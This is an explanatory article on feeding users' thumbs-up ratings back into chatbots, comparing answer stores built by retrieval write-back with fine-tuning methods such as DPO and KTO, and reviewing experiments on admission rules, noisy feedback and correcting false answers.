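# Letting a chatbot learn from its top-rated answers: retrieval, fine-tuning and the risks of user feedback

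## What does it mean to feed rated answers back into a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary language, and nearly all chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned the patterns of language and many facts from a huge body of text. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and store the clicks in a database. In *How do you allow users to provide feedback on answers*, a question on a Microsoft developer forum, Bao (2024) imagined a table of questions, answers and ratings and asked "what would you do with those?" Bao wanted later answers to resemble the well-rated ones. A forum moderator replied that the ratings should be used to train the model further. The chatbot could also keep its top-rated answers in a searchable collection and consult them when someone asks a similar question.

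Training changes the model itself, whereas looking things up changes only the text the model is given.

### How a model writes, and two ways to change the result

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI.

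A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a user's correction does not change them. When a chatbot seems to remember something, the software has usually saved a note and added it to the text the model receives.

That text, called the prompt, typically holds the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest question, and everything in it shifts the probabilities of what comes next. With the same weights, a model will answer curtly or patiently depending on the instructions, and it will answer questions about a shop's refund policy much better if the policy is in the prompt. But a prompt has a maximum length, and longer prompts cost more to process, so an operator with ten thousand documents has to choose which parts to include.

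Retrieval makes that choice automatically. The operator first splits the documents into short passages. An embedding model, a separate and usually smaller model, turns each passage into a vector, meaning a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

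similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q · d is the result of multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. The system pastes the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages, and the model writes the answer. If the operator deletes a passage from the collection, it no longer appears in any later prompt.

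The similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the topic of the question. A false passage on the right topic can score as high as a true one, so the accuracy of the chatbot's answers depends heavily on what the operator lets into the collection.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples. Each example adjusts the model's weights so that the answer it contains becomes a little more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a model behaves before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model straight from pre-training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar properties of 2009. Fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers gets a model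 to answer the question and stop.

Sometimes developers have only people's judgments of answers and no ideal answer to copy. Preference tuning uses those judgments to make liked answers more probable and disliked ones less. Lambert describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates many practice answers, the reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the language model's weights towards higher scores. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines the reward model as a separate model that predicts human preference and gives any text a single number. Developers need it because no team of people could rate every practice answer. However, this means the chatbot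 trains on predictions of what people would like, which can be wrong.

Both routes are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers gathering user feedback after release and then updating their systems, often by continual fine-tuning and by connecting models to external databases.

### The rating loop

Feeding rated answers back into a chatbot takes four steps: answer, rate, select and reuse. Suppose an internet provider's support chatbot answers a question about a router. The customer reacts, and the system records some part of the reaction as a verdict. This record, the rating signal, might be a thumb, an emoji, an edit that the customer kept or an annoyed follow-up. The system then selects some answers by an admission rule, such as at least five votes with nine in ten of them positive. It reuses the selected answers, which changes the answer the next customer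 gets. That customer rates the new answer, and the cycle, the rating loop, repeats.

Plenty of systems collect ratings without ever closing this loop. A rating can go to five places:

1. A quality report. The operator counts thumbs to see how the chatbot is doing. *Who's in Charge?* examines ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in this spirit.
2. The choice of prompt. The operator runs two versions of the standing instructions side by side and keeps the one that earns better ratings.
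3. The ranking of retrieved texts. If answers that draw on a certain document keep getting thumbs down, the search can place that document lower.
4. The answer store. The chatbot's well-rated answers, or lessons drawn from them, go into a searchable collection, and retrieval brings them into later prompts. Adding a chatbot's own output to the collection it searches is write-back.
5. The weights. The operator fine-tunes the model on well-rated answers, or uses good and bad ratings together for preference tuning.

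Only the answer store and the weights reuse the answer itself. With the other three, the rating helps the operator judge or adjust something else, and the text of the answer stays in the log. A wrong answer that users liked will make a quality report slightly too favorable, but in an answer store or a training set it can reach other users.

Most experience with thumbs ratings comes from the quality report, which requires little of them. In the Claude data, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that 75.7% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% the month after, but warned that people who click are a self-selected group. That group can also be very small. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers, and found thumbs on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. That is enough for an operator who wants a rough trend, but one who wants to pick out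 individual answers for reuse would have almost no evidence about most of them.

### A chatbot with a curated library

One small bot shows how much a system can use votes without feeding its own rated answers back in. In 2023 ArthurB, a user of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take newcomers through common misconceptions about the subject. In the announcement, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, ArthurB proposed retrieval over the forum's posts and similar writing, and argued that this made fine-tuning unnecessary. If such a bot failed, ArthurB expected it to give irrelevant answers more often than answers that contradicted the forum's prevailing views.

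Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, responded by building AlignmentSearch. They took an existing collection of papers, books and posts on AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and cut it into blocks of about 220 tokens. They labelled each block with its source's author and title, so that a search for one researcher's opinion would return that researcher's writing. Converting the 1.2 gigabytes of text into vectors cost about $50. ChatGPT then answered each question using the blocks whose vectors were nearest to it, with citations.

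From the start, the students used votes to decide what went into this library. LessWrong readers vote posts up and down, and the students removed posts with negative scores. They also planned to make the search favour a set of questions and answers that people had written and edited for Stampy, a separate project working on a similar bot. They planned to use thumbs buttons to compare prompts and, as they told one reader, to tune how strongly the search should prefer good sources. The plans did not include adding the bot's answers to the library.

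The team at AISafety.info, the site run by specialists and volunteers that hosts Stampy, built its own chatbot on top of AlignmentSearch. *AI Safety Chatbot*, the post that launched the prototype, describes a revised library that put quality ahead of quantity and added new articles from selected sources. The team again planned to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to compare prompts. It was also considering fine-tuning a model, but on human-written answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the bot serves a human-written answer when one matches the question and otherwise generates its own.

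In the comments on the launch post, readers discussed how the team might find feedback buried in the chat logs. One proposed, presumably as a joke, to 'rename your "logs" directory to "sources"'. This would be write-back with no admission rule, since everything in the logs would become a source. The team could add a safeguard by admitting only the answers with the best thumbs ratings.

Keeping top-rated answers would help with the questions newcomers ask over and over. An explanation that worked for fifty of them is worth saving, and research papers seldom explain things at that level. Experiments with answer stores have measured real gains on some tasks. But stored answers would come from the chatbot, unlike the library's current passages, which come from articles that people wrote and that a doubtful reader can check. If the chatbot misread a paper, later answers could repeat the mistake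 without anyone, or any search, returning to the paper. Old answers would probably also crowd out the articles, because an answer to nearly the same question, in nearly the same words, tends to match a new question more closely than a paragraph from a paper does.

The voters would also change, from forum readers who often know the subject to users of an introductory chatbot, many of whom come because they don't. An early tester asked AlignmentSearch why people think AI is an existential risk, and it produced a fluent paragraph with three citations. The tester counted this as a failure on a basic question, but a newcomer might well have given it a thumbs up.

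### The self-feeding chatbot

The idea of a chatbot that learns from its own conversations is older than ChatGPT. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built what they called a self-feeding chatbot for small talk. It scored 127,712 lines from conversations between people and replied with the one that fitted best, instead of composing its own.

The deployed bot used a classifier, rather than thumbs buttons, to estimate the user's satisfaction from the conversation. The classifier relied mainly on the user's reply, since people who get a nonsensical answer tend to write things like "What are you talking about?" Hancock and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples that paid workers had rated from 1 to 5. When estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, the user's next message became a training example. Both sides play the same role in small talk, so the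 bot can learn what to say from the human's good lines. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the user's suggestion became a different kind of training example.

The test was to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. A model trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation got 30.3% right, and adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised that to 39.7%. When the model was trained on all 131,000 human examples, the new kinds added only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

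All of that new material came from users. Hancock and colleagues also tested the idea Bao would later ask about by training the bot on its own replies where estimated satisfaction was high. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% with the small starting set, and from 44.7% to 40.4% with the full one. Without the satisfaction filter, accuracy was even lower (19.3% and 39.0%), so the filter removed some bad material, but far from enough. The researchers then tried to train a classifier to pick out only the very good replies. Even with more than 34,000 examples, about three in ten of its picks were wrong at its best usable setting. They attributed this to the way users respond, making a few recognisable complaints after bad replies but simply continuing the conversation after good ones.

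The result does not transfer directly to current chatbots. The model was tiny by today's standards, the satisfaction scores were estimates, and a test that rewards matching a human's line puts a model trained to imitate a bot's lines at a disadvantage. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a closer modern equivalent, in which small language models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Learning from users' reactions worked only when the judge accepted few failed attempts and users knew how their task had turned out. In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, and 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which a customer had thanked it.

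## Can a chatbot look up its own top-rated answers, and does it help?

A chatbot can search its own past answers with the same methods used to search documents, and in several experiments this raised its success rate, sometimes by a lot. But most of those experiments used an answer key to choose which answers to keep, and an answer key is far more reliable than users' thumbs-up ratings.

### How an answer store works

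Suppose a customer asks the internet provider's chatbot why a router is blinking orange. The chatbot answers from the manual and the customer clicks thumbs up. If the answer passes the admission rule, the software saves a record containing the question, the answer, the manual passages behind it, the votes so far and the date. The model will later read only the question and the answer. The operator uses the other fields for upkeep. When a page of the manual changes, the operator can find and remove every stored answer that relied on it, and can use the date to retire old answers.

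Experimental systems usually compute the record's vector from the question alone, because the next customer will also ask a question, and people with the same problem tend to describe it in similar words. Retrieval then works as it does for documents, except that it returns past questions with their answers. The model uses these as worked examples to write a new answer.

The most common ranking uses similarity alone, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models. Some designs also favour recent entries, or entries that a language model has scored as important. Votes can enter the ranking in the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, worked out a method that counts how well each entry has served before. Their system first collects the most similar entries and drops any below a minimum similarity. It then ranks the rest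 by

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q

Here Q is the entry's success score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much past success counts against similarity. The system puts both quantities on a common scale before adding them. The similarity filter matters, because without it a high λ would let a much-liked answer about billing outrank a plain one about routers. Each time an entry goes into a prompt, the system updates its score:

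new Q = old Q + α · (r − old Q)

The result r could be 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and α is a small step size. With α at 0.1 and a starting score of 0.5, one thumbs up raises an answer's score to 0.55 and a second raises it to 0.595. An answer that nine in ten users like will settle near 0.9, so two early thumbs up cannot push a new answer past it, though someone with many accounts could. Zhang and colleagues proved that the long-run variance of Q is at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single result, which limits typical swings for the well-liked answer to about 0.07 around 0.9. A larger α would make the score react faster when an answer goes out of date, but also fluctuate more.

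Zhang and colleagues took r from task results, such as whether a program ran, rather than from users. Averaged across four benchmarks, the share of tasks their system solved at least once was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest rival memory system.

The update's weakness is that it gives every entry in the prompt the same credit, whichever one helped. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated 3,000 rounds of a comparable scheme. The score of an entry that went out of date after round 100 correctly fell from about 0.97 to 0.17. But an entry that merely appeared repeatedly alongside a useful one finished at 0.77, about the same as the useful one. A wrong answer about routers could likewise get credit for thumbs up earned by the right answer next to it.

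Stored answers can also contradict the manual, for instance after a software update changes what an orange light means. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built a customer-service agent for a simulated bank, with a rule that the bank's documents override any stored lesson that conflicts with them. A rule like this works only if the model follows it and the relevant document is in the prompt. Stored answers can crowd the manual out of the search results, so an operator would do well to search the two collections separately and reserve space in the prompt for passages from the manual.

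### Whole answers or short lessons

A store can also hold short lessons instead of full answers. The exchange about the router might become "If the light blinks orange after a power cut, wait ten minutes before resetting." *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes systems from 2021 and 2022 that saved users' corrections and added them to the prompt when a similar question came up.

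A prompt can hold more lessons than full answers, and even a failed answer can yield a warning. But general lessons often miss patterns that depend on context, according to *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), which therefore also retrieved the five most similar past cases, with critiques of each. The model also usually writes the lessons itself, and it can draw the wrong lesson from a good answer.

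Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, had the model save its lessons in text files, which it found by reading their names. Most tasks were writing tasks with unusual scoring guides, some of which rewarded fragmented or poetic prose. A judge model scored each piece and gave feedback, and the writing model then updated its files. In a mixed run of 12 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 on the last tasks of each type, against 0.52 without memory or feedback. People can easily read and correct such files, though choosing among thousands of file names would be harder. Judge models used the same guides to give both the feedback and the scores, so the experiment shows that saved lessons can help a model meet a judge's scoring preferences on later tasks, but it would be harder to learn from users who disagree with one another.

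Elaborate processing does not always help, either. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain search over raw conversation logs with three systems that organise past conversations into memories. The tests used 11 datasets and a language model that played the users. None of the three systems consistently beat plain search, and the results were similar when the feedback consisted of simulated clicks on "like" and "copy". On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model with no memory did better than every memory system. An operator could reasonably start with whole answers and a simple search.

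### Keeping only the right answers

In the closest test of that simple design, *StreamBench*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) had models work through long series of questions. After each answer, the system learned only whether the answer was right, a signal they likened to thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One version saved each question with its whole answer if the answer was judged right, and retrieved the most similar saved pairs for each new question.

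The largest gain came on a medical task, choosing among 49 diagnoses for each of 1,764 patient profiles. Average accuracy across three models rose from 52.85% with no examples to 70.56% with retrieved ones. Using the same correct examples in every prompt gave 60.98%, so finding similar cases probably accounts for part of the benefit. Gains were smaller in Python programming, from 37.70% to 41.30%, and on questions that required combining several documents, from 48.49% to 54.80%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, improved from 70.64% to 92.01% on the medical task.

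Wrong answers helped little even when they were labeled as wrong. When the system stored every answer with a note on whether it was right, accuracy on the diagnoses was only 54.02%. When Wu and colleagues showed the models only wrong answers, marked as wrong, the models sometimes did worse than with no examples.

So much depends on the verdict, which was always correct in these tests. A patient who has just read a plausible diagnosis could not give such a reliable verdict.

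Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much worse agents (AI systems that carry out tasks as well as converse) perform under a looser admission rule. They gave three agents a small starting store each. One agent queried hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four admission rules.

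| Admission rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what agrees with the answer key | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding every output to the store made all three agents perform worse than adding none, though only slightly for the third. Adding only the outputs that a language model approved nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, but it left the driving agent worse off than adding none. Xiong and colleagues traced this to copying. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, including any mistakes, and could then be stored too. Their strictest rule, which they called human evaluation, used an answer key instead of human judges. A rule based on real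 users' ratings would presumably perform somewhere between adding everything and matching the key, depending on how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Software checks instead of votes

Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, tried write-back with neither users nor an answer key to guard the store. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieved text.) Each answer had to pass three automatic checks:

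1. Support by sources. For every sentence in the answer, a separate model estimates the probability that a retrieved passage implies it, and the software takes the best passage for each sentence. The average must reach 0.65.
2. Attribution. The software works out what share of the answer's citations point to passages that the search really returned.
3. Novelty. The answer's similarity to the nearest text already in the collection can be at most 0.90, which keeps out near-duplicates.

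Chinthala tested the system with a small Llama model on four sets of questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Stack Overflow. The system's coverage averaged 40.58%, compared with 20.33% for ordinary retrieval. An unchecked version had the highest coverage, at 70.50%, but it added 500 documents, while the system added 140.

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search found a text within a set distance. It does not measure whether the chatbot's answer was right, and Chinthala reported no figure for that. Adding almost any text on the topics of the questions will raise coverage, which explains why the unchecked version had higher coverage. Ordinary retrieval scored 0% on three of the four sets, so those collections began with almost nothing close to the questions. On Stack Overflow, where the collection suited the questions, the checks and write-back raised coverage only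 from 81.3% to 84.3%.

Citations got worse with write-back. On a scale that combines how many citations were correct with how many of the correct ones the answer included, ordinary retrieval scored 58.26%, checked write-back 33.03% and unchecked write-back 16.75%. The checks prevented some of the damage, but each question took 71 seconds instead of 32. It is unclear why the unchecked version had 500 documents, since only 400 of each set's 500 questions were for building the store and the other 100 were for testing. If the store held an answer to all 500, the system was searching a collection that already contained its own answers to the test questions.

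Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did measure whether answers were correct. Their method, *WRITEBACK-RAG*, which they describe as training the knowledge base, starts with questions with known answers and scores the model on each one with and without retrieval. Where retrieval helps, the method tests the retrieved documents one at a time to find the useful ones. A language model then combines those documents into a single passage of roughly 70 to 95 tokens, without seeing the known answer. The passages added to the collection are therefore rewritten sources and include none of the chatbot's past answers to users.

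The passages improved results in all 48 combinations of four retrieval methods, six benchmarks and two models, by an average of 2.14 percentage points. Fact-checking improved most, by 4.79 points. These gains are small compared with a doubling of coverage, but they measure correct answers. Lu and colleagues also kept the new passages in a separate index, so an operator can inspect or discard them without changing the originals. Their method has no step for deleting a single passage or resolving a contradiction between two, and it needs labelled answers, which a chatbot's operator rarely has for the questions users ask.

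### Ninety-seven banking tasks

The experiment by Tablan and colleagues looks more like a working service. A language model plays a bank customer and asks the bank's agent for something. The agent has to find the applicable rules among about 700 policy documents and update a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent ran on Mistral Large, with frozen weights, and attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. After each attempt it wrote down a lesson in the form "WHEN this is the situation, THEN do this", which it could look up later.

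Without a memory, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. A right-or-wrong verdict after each attempt raised this to 10.3%. When the agent also received the correct actions after each failure, it succeeded in 17.0%. Without a memory, the agent failed 84 tasks in all four tries. With corrections, it solved 22 of them at least once.

With verdicts alone it solved five. This result is the one to compare with a rating system, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like a verdict, contains no correction. After a failure, the model can learn from a verdict only what to avoid. The gain from verdicts was also fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections, but Tablan and colleagues did not test it with verdicts alone.

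The agent may have saved answers to tasks it would see again rather than learned anything general. In the first round, its store held lessons from most of the earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. Yet it solved only five tasks in that round with verdicts and nine with corrections, compared with six with no memory. Nearly all the improvement came when the same tasks were repeated. After a correction, the software saved a rule only if it contained the decisive details of the correct solution word for word.

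Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation. They also point out that one model's lessons helped the other, as Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. This shows that a second model can use the rules, but both models faced the same 97 tasks, and Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure success on new kinds of task. A store that helps only with recurring problems would still be useful on a support line, where the same few problems come up every day.

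A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the verdicts came from a comparison with the correct database and contained no errors, whereas the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment often said thank you after failures. Each condition also ran only once. All three authors work for The Memory Company, and the experiment used its memory product, Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They have released the code and data, so others can repeat the test with noisier feedback.

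### Where users' reactions already decide

Some companies let user reactions change what a bot says, mostly in tools for programmers. Gupta (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Shut Up*, describes Greptile's bot, which comments on proposed code changes. At first, developers acted on only about 19% of its comments, and most of the rest were true but trivial. When Gupta's team put examples of good and bad comments into the prompt, the bot got worse, apparently because the model picked up superficial features of the examples. This suggests that liked answers may not work as examples by themselves.

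The team then stored vectors of each customer's past comments and used them as a filter. The software blocked a new comment if it closely resembled at least three that developers had voted down, unless it also resembled three that they had liked. A comment counted as liked if a developer gave it a thumbs-up or acted on it. Within two weeks, developers were acting on more than 55% of the comments. This is the company's own before-and-after figure, and blocking trivial comments raises the percentage even if the bot finds no additional bugs. Greptile lets reactions suppress comments about style, but never comments about critical problems.

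The code-review bot described in Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* turns reactions, replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules. It activates the rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful, and users can edit or delete them. Reactions therefore help decide which lessons the bot stores, but they are one signal among several, and they come from professionals judging comments on code they know.

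Operators of chatbots for the general public can be more cautious. Social Intents' *Improving Response Quality*, a help page for a commercial website chatbot, tells operators to correct bad answers and save the corrected versions for the bot to use, so a person approves every stored answer.

There appears to be no public trial in which ordinary users' votes alone decided which answers a chatbot stored, and its later answers were checked for correctness. Companies may have run one privately, but Ai and colleagues noted that no commercial language-model service had released its user logs, so outsiders have little data to study. A good trial would compare three versions of the same chatbot: one without an answer store, one with a store of top-rated answers, and one with an equally large store picked at random from the same conversations. Experts would grade the later answers without knowing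 which version produced them. The random store is needed to separate any benefit of the votes from the benefit of seeing past answers at all, since these might help simply by showing the model the expected format.

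## How does this differ from fine-tuning on the same answers?

An operator who has collected thousands of well-rated answers can also train the model on them. The chatbot will then answer differently even when the prompt contains only the customer's question. The operator no longer depends on a search to find the right record, but also loses the ability to open a record and see where an answer came from.

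### Training on liked answers, pairs and single thumbs

The simplest method is imitation, which uses only the answers that users liked. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

sum over all liked answers of log p(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y when asked x. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Imitation raises the probability of everything in a liked answer, including its mistakes, and doesn't use thumbs-down ratings.

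Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to state it as true half the time. Their method, DPO, therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same question, of which a person preferred one. To write it down, it helps to define an answer's shift, meaning how far training has raised its log-probability:

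s(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

The model before this round of training supplies p₀. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · (s(liked) − s(disliked)))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. At first both shifts are 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the liked answer and halving that of the disliked one lowers the loss to 0.626.

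A lone thumbs-up cannot supply such a pair. The customer has to see two answers to one question, perhaps side by side or after pressing a button for another try. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed that requirement. Their method needs only a question, an answer and a verdict of good or bad:

loss for a liked answer = λ₊ · (1 − σ(β · (s(y) − z)))

loss for a disliked answer = λ₋ · (1 − σ(β · (z − s(y))))

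Here z is the average shift across the answers the model now tends to write. If training makes liked answers more likely through a change that does the same for most answers, z also rises and the loss barely changes. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers.

The factors λ₊ and λ₋ correct for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ₊ × (number of liked answers) is between 1 and 1.5 times λ₋ × (number of disliked answers). With three thumbs up for every thumbs down, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's data on Claude, λ₊ could stay at 1 while λ₋ would be between 2 and 3. In one test they kept only one answer per question, which cut the training data by 72%, and KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full pairs. The labels in that test came from research datasets, not from customers'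 casual clicks.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model goes beyond the answers that users have rated. The reward model r usually learns from pairs, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, liked) − r(x, disliked))

Training then maximises the following, averaged over the chatbot's practice answers:

r(x, y) − β · s(y)

Subtracting β · s(y) penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text like the text people rated. An operator who has only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers can train the reward model to predict a thumbs-up instead. DPO has the same goal but doesn't need a reward model or new answers generated during training, so it is simpler to run and takes less compute.

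DPO and KTO also treat mistaken ratings differently. Suppose customers preferred a false answer to a true one, but most other training examples support the truth. DPO gives that pair more weight as training moves the model towards the true answer. KTO gives an example less weight when the model's shift strongly contradicts the rating, so it partly ignores the mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against mislabelled feedback but risks neglecting correct examples that are hard to learn. Neither method would protect the model from a falsehood that most customers like, because nothing in the data would contradict it.

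### One false answer on both routes

Suppose the internet provider's router shows an orange light when there is a fault on the line. A customer asks about the light, and the chatbot wrongly replies that the router has overheated and should stay unplugged for an hour. Line faults often clear within that time, so the advice seems to work and several customers click thumbs up.

In an answer store, the reply becomes one record. It enters the prompt when someone asks a similar question, so it will almost never affect a customer asking about an invoice. When a technician notices the error, the operator can find the record, look up which conversations it entered (if the software logs this) and delete it. But the chatbot may have based further answers on the record, and some of those may have been added to the store too. The operator also has to find these, which is much easier if each record lists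 the records that were in the prompt when the chatbot wrote it.

Fine-tuning on the same reply makes its words slightly more probable. One example among thousands will probably have little effect, but a popular answer turns up in many conversations in slightly different words, and varied repetition is a good way to teach a model a new fact. The effect may also spread to other questions. For example, the model might begin to blame overheating for slow connections or for faults in other devices. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns new facts, the words of the answers become much more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

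When a customer complains about a false answer from a fine-tuned chatbot, the operator can search the training data for similar statements, but nothing in the answer shows which examples contributed to it. Removing a false example from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The operator has to return to an earlier version and lose everything useful the model has learned since, or retrain from that version without the false answer. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power, makes this easier. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. An operator who keeps each month's set separate can remove the month with the error, but also loses that month's good answers.

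Training the model on the correct answer may only hide the error. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small models twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. In 54 cases, the model later failed every question about an earlier fact, but a sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost facts, but the result is a reason for operators to test a corrected model with many differently worded questions.

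Personal data raises a similar problem. If a liked answer includes a customer's name and address, retrieval could show them word for word to another customer the same day. The operator can prevent this with filters or separate stores for each customer, and can delete a record on request. A model fine-tuned on the answer may rarely or never reproduce the details, but the operator cannot reliably check, and removing them requires retraining.

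| | Answer store | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text in the prompt | The model's weights |
| Speed | Takes effect at the next question | Takes effect after a training run, from hours to months later |
| Cost | Adding an answer is cheap, but every prompt that uses it is longer | Training and testing are expensive, but prompts stay short |
| Reach | Questions that the search matches to the record | Potentially any question |
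| Traceability | A log can show which records were in the prompt | Nothing links an answer to particular examples |
| Reversal | Delete the record and its copies | Retrain, or return to an earlier version |
| Dependence on search quality | High | None, but the model may fail to recall what it learned |
| Personal data | Can appear word for word, but the operator can delete it | May resurface unpredictably, and removal requires retraining |

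The store's advantages shrink as it fills up. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes external memory as easy to update and interpret, but warns that stale documents come to dominate the search results and poor entries pile up unless the operator removes them. Search can also miss a useful record. For example, a customer who asks why video calls freeze every evening may need the record about line faults, but the question and the record share hardly any words. Repeated searches can turn up indirect connections. A fine-tuned model doesn't need to search for knowledge stored in its weights, but *Cortex* (2026), which presents a method for moving useful context into weights, cautions that the model may still fail to recall it.

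### Can training teach a chatbot new facts?

Early comparisons strongly favoured retrieval for facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written by GPT-4, about US events too recent to be in their training data. Mistral 7B got 48.1% right unaided. Further training on the relevant Wikipedia articles raised this to 50.4%, and training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. Retrieval without further training raised it to 87.5%. Adding the paraphrase training to retrieval lowered the score to 83.0%. The comparison suited retrieval, because the questions came directly from passages that the search could find.

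Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found another drawback of fine-tuning in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They varied how many training examples contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, its tendency to make things up rose in proportion.

This could easily affect a chatbot that answers from documents. If it copied a price from the current tariff sheet into a liked answer, that price is probably not in the model's weights. Training on the question and answer alone teaches the model to state a price without looking it up, and it may then do the same for products it knows nothing about. The operator could include the tariff sheet in the training example, so that the model is trained to read prices from it instead of memorising them.

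Later work has found better ways to teach facts through training, but models still forget them. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence, then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in two fixed forms, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model reached 91% with the fact in the prompt, though under more lenient grading. Whether a model kept an old fact depended most on how the researchers trained it on later ones. In a rating loop, training on next month's liked answers could therefore determine how much the chatbot retains of this month's. These were small models learning facts that mostly contradicted what they knew, which is harder than reinforcing answers they already tend to give.

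Text added to every prompt can also do damage. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) updated a model with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. A method that kept rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions picked up the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one form of fine-tuning, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, the best of the methods that changed the weights, learned changed facts without a comparable loss elsewhere, but it relied on a correct verdict for each answer. Its accuracy dropped when the researchers gave it a much noisier task, predicting whether a company's shares would rise after its annual report.

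*FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models do not reliably follow retrieved text that contradicts what they learned in pre-training. Retrieval still seems better for facts that may change, such as prices and opening hours, because the operator can edit the collection. Fine-tuning is better suited to habits, such as asking which router a customer has before suggesting a repair.

### Training on live feedback

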